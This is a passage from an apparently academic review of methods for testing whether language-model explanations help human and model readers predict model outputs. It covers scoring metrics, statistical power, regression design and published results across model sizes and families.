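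However, much of the gain in accuracy comes from the scoring, because the experimenters counted it as an error when a model reader declined to guess. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, it guessed on 85% of the follow-ups, up from 52%, but its accuracy when it did guess barely changed, from 84% to 86%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 81%, a gain of 13 points instead of 30. The same calculation reduces GPT-4.1's gain from 16 points to about 7.

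The human readers were 28 student volunteers with good English, most of whom often used language models. They saw explanations only from GPT-4, for 50 of the original questions and their follow-ups. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and a difference this small could be due to chance. Readers' average confidence in their ability to predict GPT-4 rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

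How much the explanations helped also depended on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when the follow-up added facts. It barely rose on follow-ups that language models wrote freely, and on those by GPT-3.5 it fell from 56% to 54%. People did worst when the follow-up changed an assumption, with 36% correct before the explanation and 40% after, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

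Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they included a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. One participant read that programmes in the United States provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that the robot would think few pupils were guaranteed a lunch. Explanations seemed to help less when the question changed a condition they hadn't addressed. A participant who read that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align" couldn't tell whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737-800 once the conditions were different.

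In other cases a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the robot would answer that police work is dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine the robot's answer to the follow-up question. Hong and Roth found that people in such cases had often started with a correct prediction, based on a simple rule such as expecting the same answer again, and then changed their minds. A larger model's more specific explanations could mislead people in the same way.

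The model readers were poor substitutes for these participants. The weaker model's predictions matched people's on 60% of the shared items without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger model's predictions matched on about 57% in both cases. Two readers answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

### Testing whether a model reader can stand in for people

Mills and colleagues checked their model reader more thoroughly. Their question set, ALMANACS, contains yes-or-no questions on twelve topics related to AI safety, including hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions have no agreed right answers. Each one comes from a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases used to fill them in the test questions never appear in the examples.

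GPT-4, as the reader, received the ten example questions most similar to a new question, with the target model's answers, and predicted the probability that the target would answer "yes" to the new question. The score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the predicted probability is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. The target models were flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). The explanations were reasons the target had generated, similar questions it had answered differently, or one of two kinds of word highlighting.

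None of the four explanation methods reliably helped. The average error for flan-alpaca was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For Vicuna, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. Vicuna's own written explanations did particularly badly on questions about the model's own abilities, raising the error from 0.12 to 0.27. Mills and colleagues suggest that the written explanations focused on one scenario and did little to show what would happen in a different one.

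The result could also have meant that GPT-4 can't use explanations. To test this, the experimenters replaced the target with a simple formula, so that they could write explanations they knew to be accurate. GPT-4 was able to use these explanations, since its error fell from 0.54 without one to 0.30 with a rough description of which phrases mattered and in which direction, and to 0.16 with the exact weights.

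The ten hired people then predicted answers on five of the topics. Overall, no method clearly helped them either, and they were less accurate than GPT-4 on almost every topic. On hiring decisions, however, written reasons and highlighted words did help people, while GPT-4 did equally well with or without them. GPT-4's results therefore understated the benefit to people, whereas in Hong and Roth's study the model readers gained far more than people did. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction can remove it.

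For one topic, Mills and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 20 billion parameters. They predicted the models' answers with a simple statistical method and no explanations. Larger models tended to be slightly harder to predict, though there were large exceptions. A larger model's accuracy makes it easier to predict on film reviews, but not on questions with no right answer.

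Some researchers train a reader for the task instead of prompting a general-purpose model. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein did this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), which Sun included in the 2026 thesis. Their target models were BERT and BART, two small language models that labelled pairs of sentences, or claims paired with evidence, as implication, contradiction or neither. The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases, with one member of each pair from each text. For each explanation method, the researchers trained a reader on the target's labels with the highlights marked, and compared it with a reader trained without the highlights.

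Pairs of phrases helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised the reader's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. Sun and colleagues gave every type of explanation the same number of distinct words, so the advantage did not come from showing more text.

No people made predictions in this study. Sun and colleagues justify using trained readers by citing Pruthi and colleagues for a strong correlation between automated scores and human results. But in Pruthi and colleagues' own test with people, the differences were not statistically significant. A trained reader can also learn patterns from thousands of examples that a person would not notice. Sun and colleagues showed the highlights at test time as well, arguing that highlights contain no information beyond the input. But Pruthi and colleagues' cheating highlights did add information, because their position alone revealed the label. The 7.9 points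 are therefore good evidence that the highlights carry information a trained model can use, but weak evidence that they would help a person.

### When a model reader is good enough

Researchers don't need to check model readers against human ones if their question is about model readers, such as whether one language model can use another's explanations to monitor it. Model readers are also useful for preparing a human study, because they can reveal confusing instructions, tasks with too high a baseline, and prompts that produce empty explanations before anyone pays participants.

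If the conclusion is about people, the model reader has to be checked against human readers on the comparison between model sizes. A model reader that overstates the gain by 10 points for every target model still gets the differences between sizes right. If it overstates the gain by 10 points only for the largest model, it adds a difference between sizes that human readers would not show. The explanations shown to people should therefore include some from at least the smallest and largest models in each family.

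People and the model reader should see the same reviews, explanations and instructions, and both should have to choose a label every time. A model reader whose accuracy without explanations is close to people's is a better choice than the strongest one available, because it has about as much room to improve as they do.

High overall agreement between people and a model reader doesn't show that explanations help both equally. Suppose that, without explanations, each correctly predicts 80 of a target model's labels for 100 reviews, and their predictions differ on 10 reviews. With explanations, people still get 80 right and the model reader gets 88, and their predictions again differ on 10. Agreement is 90% in both phases, yet the explanations helped only the model reader. The experimenter should compare the gains in accuracy separately for each target model, and check whether people's gains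 rank the target model sizes in the same order as the model reader's gains.

Agreement between model readers and people is still worth reporting alongside the agreement among people, which sets a realistic standard. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but they tested only two tasks. Agreement among several model readers is weaker evidence. Three of the four model readers that Poché and colleagues tested made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but they could easily share a tendency that people don't have.

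Deliberately bad explanations are another way to check readers. Chen and colleagues took questions that a target model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had *not* chosen. The share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% with normal explanations to 38.2% with these. A reader who predicts equally well with both kinds is not using the explanations, whether that reader is a language model or an inattentive person.

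If people and the model reader show similar gains at each size, within the margins of error, the model reader can reasonably replace people for the remaining reviews from the same task. A new task needs a new check, since even in ALMANACS the match varied by topic. If the model reader gains more from the larger model's explanations and people do not, the experimenter should report the two results separately and use only the human one to answer the question about people, even though the human sample is smaller.

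## Scoring the predictions and testing for an effect of size

The experiment measures how often readers correctly predict each target model's labels with and without explanations. There are three common ways to turn these two figures into a score, and the choice can change which model scores highest.

The simplest score is the accuracy with explanations. The other two are the simulatability gain and its normalized version, NSG, which Mayne and colleagues introduced:

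Gain = accuracy with explanations − baseline

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An NSG of 1 means readers with explanations predicted every label correctly, 0 means the explanations did not change readers' accuracy, and a negative value means the explanations lowered it.

### Three scores, three rankings

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader labels 90% of film reviews correctly, a large model with 32 billion parameters labels 95% correctly, and a small one with 4 billion labels 70% correctly. As in the earlier film-review example, there are two classes, the reader's errors are independent of the model's, and a reader without explanations predicts that the model will give the label that seems right to the reader. This prediction is correct when the reader and the model are both right or both wrong, so the baseline is (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.05)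 = 0.86 for the large model and (0.90 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.66 for the small one. Suppose explanations raise the accuracy of the reader's predictions to 0.90 for the large model and 0.76 for the small one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy with explanations | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 4 |
| NSG | 29% | 29% |

The large model wins on accuracy, the small one wins on gain, and NSG is about equal.

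Accuracy with explanations is enough for someone who only wants to know how well users can predict a model's labels. It is a poor measure of the explanations themselves, because the large model's baseline is 20 points higher. Chen and colleagues' simulation precision has no baseline, so it has the same weakness. The gain over the baseline favours the small model, which has room to gain 34 points, while the large model has room for only 14. The leakage-adjusted score of Hase and colleagues is an average of two gains, so it has the same bias. NSG is the share of the reader's wrong predictions that the explanations correct, after subtracting any new mistakes they cause.

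The two sets of explanations can have equal NSG and still differ in how informative they are about the models. For the large model, the reader predicts 14 labels per hundred wrongly, and in 9.5 of these the model is right and the reader has misjudged the review. An explanation can correct these errors by pointing out, say, a sarcastic phrase that the reader missed. For the small model, the reader predicts 34 wrongly, and in 27 of these the reader is right about the review and the model is wrong. An explanation can correct these only by showing how the model goes wrong, which is arguably harder and more useful to someone supervising the model. The gain is therefore worth reporting separately for reviews that the target model labelled correctly and reviews that it labelled wrongly.

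NSG also becomes unstable when the baseline is high, because it divides by a small number. An error of one percentage point in the accuracy with explanations changes NSG by about 3 points for the small model and 7 for the large one, and would change it by 20 points at a baseline of 0.95. With 500 predictions, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which alone would make the large model's NSG uncertain by about 19 points. Dividing by a small number also makes losses look larger. If explanations lower the reader's accuracy by 14 points, NSG is −41% for the small model and −100% for the large one.

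For the same reason, it matters whether accuracies are averaged before or after calculating NSG. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 0.96 to 0.98 on an easy half of the large model's reviews, and from 0.76 to 0.82 on a hard half. NSG is 50% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, an average of 37.5%. Pooling the predictions first gives the original 29%. Mayne and colleagues averaged the accuracies before calculating NSG when they compared explanations from different models, which is safer because the easy half can't dominate the result.

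Dividing by the possible gain doesn't fully remove the baseline's influence. When Mayne and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the reader, explanations raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger reader tested on fewer pairs of inputs, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Qwen's gain was about 2.5 times Gemini's, and its NSG was still about 1.5 times as large (34% against 23%). When the baseline is high, most of the remaining errors may be cases that no explanation would settle.

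When the baselines are equal, the scores agree on which model is better, because the model with the higher accuracy also has the higher gain and the higher NSG. This is another reason to compare models on reviews that they labelled alike. When the baselines differ, a report should give both accuracies for every model so that others can calculate whichever score they prefer.

### Target models that change their answers

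The score is also limited if the target model gives different labels to the same review, because a reader can do no better than predict the most frequent label for each review. The experimenter can estimate the maximum expected score by running the model repeatedly on each changed review, recording the share of runs that gave the most frequent label, and averaging these shares over all the reviews.

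Suppose this ceiling is 0.98 for the large model in the invented example and 0.90 for the small one. Explanations then achieve 4 of 12 possible points for the large model (33%) and 10 of 24 for the small one (42%), so the small model scores higher even though the two tied on NSG. Something similar happens with real models. Mayne and colleagues measured almost the same NSG for the largest Qwen 3 model (35.6%) and the largest Gemma 3 model (34.9%). They estimated ceilings of 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma, so Qwen's explanations achieved 46% of the possible gain and Gemma's 38%. They add that explanations from a perfectly faithful model would include the model's uncertainty, but they never saw an explanation that did.

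Too few runs make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model chooses between two labels at random, the true ceiling is 50%, but on average the most frequent label will account for 75% of the answers in three runs and 62% in ten. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can find the most frequent label in half of the runs and count how often it appears in the other half.

Repeated runs are unnecessary if the model answers with only the class name and the experimenter can see the probability it gives each class. The ceiling is then the average probability of the more likely class. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using these probabilities in ordinary tests of language models because they remove the noise of sampling an answer. In a simulatability study, a reader who predicts "negative" when the model gives that class a probability of 0.8 would likewise earn 0.8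 of a point, instead of 1 or 0 depending on the run.

A model's *temperature* controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. Lowering it makes the model more consistent, but Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting, because it changes the model's behaviour and can replace one source of noise with another. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely option, so a review that it would have called negative on 51% of runs becomes negative every time. The measured ceiling rises to 100%, but a reader still has no better way to predict which label was more likely.

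### A regression for the effect of size

With more than two models, the experimenter needs a way to combine all the predictions and test for a trend. A suitable method is *mixed-effects logistic regression*, which estimates how each feature of the study changes the odds of a correct prediction (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). It also allows for the fact that the same readers and reviews appear many times. The equation could be:

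log-odds of a correct prediction = a + b·E + c·S + d·(E × S) + family + task + model + reader + review

E is 1 if the reader saw the explanation and 0 if not. S is the number of doublings in parameter count from the smallest model to the one being tested, so going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raises S by 1, as does going from 16 to 32 billion.

The coefficient c is the effect of size on predictions made without explanations. The coefficient b is the effect of explanations from the smallest model, and d, the *interaction*, is how much that effect changes each time the parameter count doubles. Only d measures whether larger models write more useful explanations. In the invented example, the two models are three doublings apart. Fitting the equation to their four accuracies gives a c of 0.38, so each doubling makes the model considerably easier to predict without explanations. But d is slightly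 negative (−0.04), so it would be a mistake to credit the explanations for readers' better predictions of the larger model.

The value of d depends on whether effects are measured in odds or percentage points. Explanations multiply the odds of a correct prediction by 1.63 for the small model and by 1.47 for the large one, so the small model is only slightly ahead in odds, though it is far ahead in percentage points. When a study reports odds, the size of the effect in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only an AI's solution had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly than people who saw one type of explanation. That is a loss of about 6 points from a starting accuracy of 80%, but about 2 points from 95%. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the data and convert the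 fitted results back into percentage points.

The terms for family and task account for differences in how predictable the models are, but explanations may also help more for one family or task than for another. The equation should therefore include interactions of E with family and with task. Otherwise, if the family with the more helpful explanations also has the larger models, its advantage will look like an effect of size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how well people understand AI explanations, similarly included every interaction between the type of explanation, the support people received and the type of question.

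The terms for reader and review prevent the analysis from treating repeated observations as independent. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a mixed-effects model to analyse an experiment in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In an earlier round of data collection, volunteers could make as many judgments as they liked. They made 8.7 on average, but 5% of them made more than 25. Without a term for the reader, an analysis would treat 25 judgments by one volunteer as if they came from 25 different people. The analysis should also let the benefit of explanations vary by reader and by review, because some people make more use of explanations than others and some reviews are easier to explain.

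Several edits of one film review form a group, and ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

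Hase and Bansal accounted for repeated readers and items by *bootstrapping*. They drew readers and items at random from their data, with replacement, and recalculated the gain. They repeated this many times to see how much the gain varied. Bootstrapping needs fewer assumptions than a regression and gives results directly in percentage points. It also suits NSG, which is a ratio and so doesn't fit easily into a regression.

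### Many predictions, few models

A study with few target models provides little evidence of a trend with size, even if it collects thousands of predictions. If size has no effect, the gains of three models will rise in order of size one time in six by chance. The chance is one in 24 for four models and one in 720 for six.

A straight line fitted to one gain per model has the same problem. To be significant at the 5% level, the slope has to be 12.7 times its standard error with three models and 4.3 times with four, compared with about twice in a large sample. Fitting a shared slope across families lowers this threshold. For the four Qwen models and three Gemma models in the specimen protocol, it would be 2.8 times the standard error, but this assumes that size has the same effect in both families.

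The regression needs a term for the individual model that lets the benefit of explanations vary from one model to the next. Without it, the analysis treats every prediction as independent evidence about the effect of size, and one unusual model, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that labelled sentence pairs badly, can produce a trend with a margin of error that is too small.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models rated the writing of language learners. The study's measure of reliability was 0.93 when the analysis treated the three as a sample from all capable models, and 0.98 when it treated them as the only models of interest. The higher figure is legitimate but applies only to those three. Similarly, a study of seven target models can show with some confidence which of the seven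 write the most useful explanations, but showing that explanations improve with size in general requires more models.

The smallest and largest models add most to the evidence for a trend, provided the smallest can still do the task. Testing the single coefficient d is better than comparing every pair of models, because seven models make 21 pairs, and about one of those comparisons would be significant by chance if size had no effect. Researchers who want the pairwise results can correct for the number of comparisons, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does automatically.

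### How many predictions a study needs

The smallest useful study compares two target models, with and without explanations, which makes four groups of predictions. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains. Its standard error follows from the variance of a single prediction, which is p(1 − p) when the accuracy is p. At an accuracy of 0.8, this is 0.16. With n independent predictions in each group, the variance of each group's accuracy is 0.16/n, and the variances of all four groups add up:

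Standard error of the difference in gain = √(4 × 0.16 / n) = 0.8 / √n

To detect a difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). For a difference of 5 percentage points:

n = (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 2,000

The study therefore needs about 2,000 predictions in each of the four groups, or 8,000 in all. Finding a 5-point difference between two accuracies would take about 1,000 predictions in each of two groups, so testing for a difference in gain takes four times as many in total. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number of predictions needed.

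If three people judged each of the 200 explanations per model in the specimen protocol, each group would contain 600 predictions. By the same formula, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more between two models. That is large, given that the gain in the invented example was 10 points for one model and 4 for the other.

Real predictions are correlated, which can lower or raise the number a study needs. When the same person predicts the same label before and after reading the explanation, the two predictions tend to agree, which makes the estimated gain more precise. If they correlate at 0.5, the study needs half as many predictions as it would if they were independent. But readers of the same explanation also tend to have similar gains, which makes the estimate less precise. If three people read each explanation and their gains correlate at 0.3, the study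 needs 1.6 times as many predictions. Adding reviews is therefore usually better than adding readers for the same reviews.

When both effects are present, simulation is more reliable than a formula. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a procedure in which the experimenter chooses a statistical test, assumes a size for the effect and for the variation between readers and between items, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and counts how often the test finds the effect. A pilot study can supply the assumptions. The experimenter must then fix the number of predictions in advance, because anyone who keeps adding data and retesting will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

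The same paper examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which people rated the output of language systems. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. With variation typical of such studies, this design could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. With 600 predictions per group, a difference in gain has to exceed 6.4 points to be significant, so if the true difference were 3 points, any significant result in the right direction would be more than twice that.

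Language models can act as readers and supply enough predictions at low cost, but with so many predictions even trivial gains become statistically significant. Poché and colleagues found statistically significant gains from explanations, but the gains were small compared with the variation between experimental settings. Adding more readers, human or artificial, also does not make up for having too few target models.

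The 2-point gain that Hong and Roth found among human readers comes from 700 predictions in each phase. If the phases were independent, the standard error of this gain would be about 2.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. The participants predicted the same answers twice, so the true interval may be narrower, but results in the two phases would have to correlate at about 0.85 for the gain to be significant. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. Detecting a 2-point gain 80% of the time would take about 9,200 independent predictions per phase for a single target model.

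## What comparisons across sizes and families have found

An ideal comparison would ask people to predict how models of many sizes, from several families, classify ordinary texts such as reviews and news articles. No published study appears to do all of this. Existing studies do parts of it, and the missing parts limit what their results can show about size.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared the explanations GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave when answering yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and when choosing the better of two replies to a post. The study used human readers for the StrategyQA questions, but it did not test a range of model sizes, a second model family or ordinary text classification.

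Its main measure is *simulation precision*, which is how often a model answers follow-up questions the way its explanation implies. The experimenters leave out questions to which the explanation implies no answer. For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it was not, which lowers the explanation's precision.

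A second measure, *simulation generality*, is how varied these follow-up questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" has high generality because it implies answers about Christians, Americans and children, while "Muslims do not consume pork" covers much less. Generality and precision were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048, so explanations that applied more widely were about as reliable as narrower ones.

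The table gives the precision of each model's explanations as a percentage. People were the readers for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 was the reader for the preferences.

| Task and order | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, reasoning before the answer | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| StrategyQA, explanation after the answer | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| Preferences, reasoning before the answer | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| Preferences, explanation after the answer | 85.2 | 91.5 |

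GPT-4's precision is about 5.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's on StrategyQA and 6.5 points higher on preferences, and both differences are statistically significant. But precision wasn't compared with a baseline, so GPT-4 may simply be easier to predict. Readers filled gaps in the explanations with ordinary human knowledge, and a model that makes fewer factual mistakes will agree with that knowledge more often. On preferences, GPT-4 was also predicting its own choices, which may be easier than predicting GPT-3.5's. Chen and colleagues caution that the difference can't be attributed to scale, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

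The precision measure can at least detect bad explanations. When a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, a drop about eight times as large as GPT-4's lead on StrategyQA. As a reader, GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as they agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.486 on StrategyQA and 0.296 on preferences. GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less (0.339 and 0.058), so a study that used it as the reader could have reached different conclusions.

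GPT-4's higher precision probably didn't come from more polished writing alone. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), although their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Chen and colleagues also report in a conference poster that the models' explanations were far less precise than those written by people.

### Explanations that help people answer

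Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested explanations from three models: T5-Large (770 million parameters), T5-3B (3 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). People answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

The study used human readers and three model sizes, but the readers were trying to answer the questions correctly, not to predict the model's answers. An explanation was "useful" if a reader's answer was wrong before seeing it and right afterward, and "not useful" if the answer afterward was wrong. If both answers were right, the experimenters recorded "unsure", because they couldn't tell whether the explanation had helped. The table shows the percentage of explanations in each category for StrategyQA and for OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice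 science questions.

| | T5-Large | T5-3B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA: useful | 15.1 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| StrategyQA: not useful | 44.1 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| StrategyQA: unsure | 40.8 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| OpenBookQA: useful | 14.9 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| OpenBookQA: not useful | 59.8 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| OpenBookQA: unsure | 25.3 | 34.5 | 29.7 |

On StrategyQA, the share of useful explanations rose by only five percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. People's accuracy after reading the explanations rose more, from 56% with T5-Large to 74% with GPT-3 (adding the "useful" and "unsure" rows). If people began equally well informed in both cases, T5-Large's explanations must have led them to abandon many right answers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was higher with T5-3B (49%) than with the largest model, GPT-3 (46%), or with T5-Large (40%).

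The models differed in training as well as size. T5-Large was trained on the whole training set and T5-3B on 128 examples, while GPT-3 had only six examples in its prompt. T5-Large was also the most accurate of the three on StrategyQA (67.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-3), even though its explanations helped people least. Joshi and colleagues then trained T5-Large further, rewarding explanations that helped another language model answer related questions. The share of its explanations that were useful rose to 17.0%, which closed more than a third of the gap to GPT-3 without changing the model's size.

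An explanation that leads people to the wrong answer can still help them predict the model's answer. One question asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but the model's explanation was that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and had a reputation as a good friend. The experimenters counted this explanation as not useful because it led people to the wrong answer. If the model had answered yes, the same explanation would have helped people predict its answer. T5-Large's high share of "not useful" explanations could therefore include many that would have helped people predict its mistakes.

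### Eighteen models in five families

The study by Mayne and colleagues comes closest to the ideal comparison. It covers 18 target models in five families, including six sizes of Qwen 3 and four of Gemma 3. It has no human readers, and it uses database records written out as sentences instead of ordinary texts.

Three of the seven datasets are medical, and the task is to predict whether a patient has heart disease, has diabetes or will have a recurrence of breast cancer. Three others involve predicting whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer will open a term deposit. In the last, Moral Machines, the task is to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original input and a changed one, or 7,000 in all. The target models wrote a detailed assessment of each original input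 and, for the records in the first six datasets, listed the factors that mattered most.

Five language models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) then predicted the target's answer to the changed input, with and without the explanation. The table shows, as percentages, their average accuracy and the NSG, which is the share of the possible gain that the explanations achieved.

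| Target model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | 95% interval for NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 9.1–13.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2 | 71.5 | 15.8 | 13.6–17.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3 | 76.7 | 24.2 | 21.8–26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2 | 80.3 | 29.2 | 26.7–31.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9 | 82.1 | 33.9 | 31.6–36.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 33.5–37.7 |
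| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 15.4–19.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 34.3–39.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 31.1–36.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 32.6–37.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 30.5–35.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 | 81.8 | 34.3 | 32.0–36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 32.3–37.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 24.3–29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 33.8 | 31.2–36.4 |
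| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 25.6–30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 28.1–33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 26.1–30.7 |

Explanations helped readers predict every model, and in the Qwen family they helped more at each larger size. With six models, that pattern is unlikely to occur by chance. NSG rose by about five points per doubling in size up to 14 billion parameters, then by little more than one point per doubling. The last rise is doubtful because readers with explanations predicted the 32B model slightly less accurately than the 14B model, and NSG rose only because their accuracy without explanations fell by more.

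Gemma's NSG improves between 1 and 4 billion parameters but not in the two larger models. Gemma 3 4B has the highest NSG of all 18 models and scores 12 points higher than Qwen 3 4B, while the 8B and 32B Qwen models differ by only 6 points. The choice of family can therefore matter more than a fourfold increase in size.

The proprietary models show no common pattern. NSG rises slightly from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.2, but the intervals overlap. The middle Claude tier scores highest in its family, and Gemini Flash scores a little higher than the more expensive Gemini Pro. The developers have not published these models' sizes, so the results compare product tiers, not parameter counts.

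NSG can also differ by a few points for other reasons. When Mayne and colleagues' prompts described Qwen3-32B as a general assistant, a professional or a specialist, its NSG on three datasets ranged from 26.3% to 29.9%. They did not consider this variation significant, but it is about as large as the differences among many of the models in the table.

Explanations from the proprietary models helped readers more when the model's stated confidence was high rather than medium. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised readers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points at high confidence and by 8.9 points at medium. The open models did not show this pattern consistently, and Qwen 3 8B's explanations helped slightly more at medium confidence. A user of a proprietary model could take its stated confidence as a rough sign of how far to rely on its explanation.

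### Whether the benefit of size levels off

Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models write weak explanations, but that explanation quality is no longer related to size above a "modest capability threshold". Prediction accuracy with explanations fits this well. It is between 79.5% and 82.4% for 14 of the 18 models, and the exceptions are the three smallest Qwen models and the smallest Gemma model.

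The smallest Qwen model's low score seems to reflect poor explanations, not a lack of room to improve. The model gave almost every input in a dataset the same label, which is very easy to state. A reader who always repeated its first answer would have been right nearly every time, yet readers given its explanations reached only 69.5%. The model did have the largest gain in its family when the baseline hid its first answer, but that baseline credits the explanation with everything readers learn from the first answer. The standard baseline does not, so it is better for judging the explanation. The trend also holds without this model, since the other five Qwen models still rise in order.

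The choice of readers may also introduce error. Four of the five readers are also target models, including the largest Qwen and Gemma models. As a reader, Gemma 3 27B seemed to favour Gemma explanations, while the OpenAI readers didn't favour their own family and Gemini 3 Flash rated the Gemini models relatively low. In a later experiment, Mayne and colleagues excluded readers from the target's own family. The six Qwen models then averaged 24.8%, compared with 25.0% in the table, and the four Gemma models averaged 28.6%, compared with 30.7%. The two experiments may not cover exactly the same questions, but having readers from the same family as the target seems to explain little of the result.

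The readers also largely agreed about which models' explanations were more useful, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Rankings based on any four of the five readers agreed at 0.95, and most changes in rank were among models in the middle, whose scores hardly differed. One unusual reader is therefore unlikely to have created the Qwen trend, but all five could share a weakness.

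Differences in post-training are harder to rule out as a cause of some of the trend in Qwen and Gemma, since developers may train their smallest models less thoroughly. When Mayne and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NSG stayed flat or fell late in pretraining, then rose during post-training, reaching 34.3% for the final 32B reasoning model. For the version without extended reasoning, one stage of training lowered NSG again.

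The levelling off could also come from how NSG works. *Self-CTRL* describes a method for training a model to behave in line with its explanations. After this training, readers' accuracy without explanations rose from 73.0% to 78.5% because the model's behaviour became more predictable in general, which lowered NSG. A similar effect might explain some of the proprietary results. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash have the highest baselines in the table and only middling NSG, but readers with explanations predicted Gemini 3 Flash more accurately than any other model.

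The readers may also have learned as much as they could from the explanations. With explanations, the two strongest readers were right 83% to 84% of the time and the other three 77% to 80%, so an average near 81% is not the highest accuracy the explanations allow. If larger models give better explanations but these readers can't use the added details, several good explainers will get similar scores. Inconsistent answers also limit the scores, but the estimated limits for the largest Qwen and Gemma models are far above their NSG.

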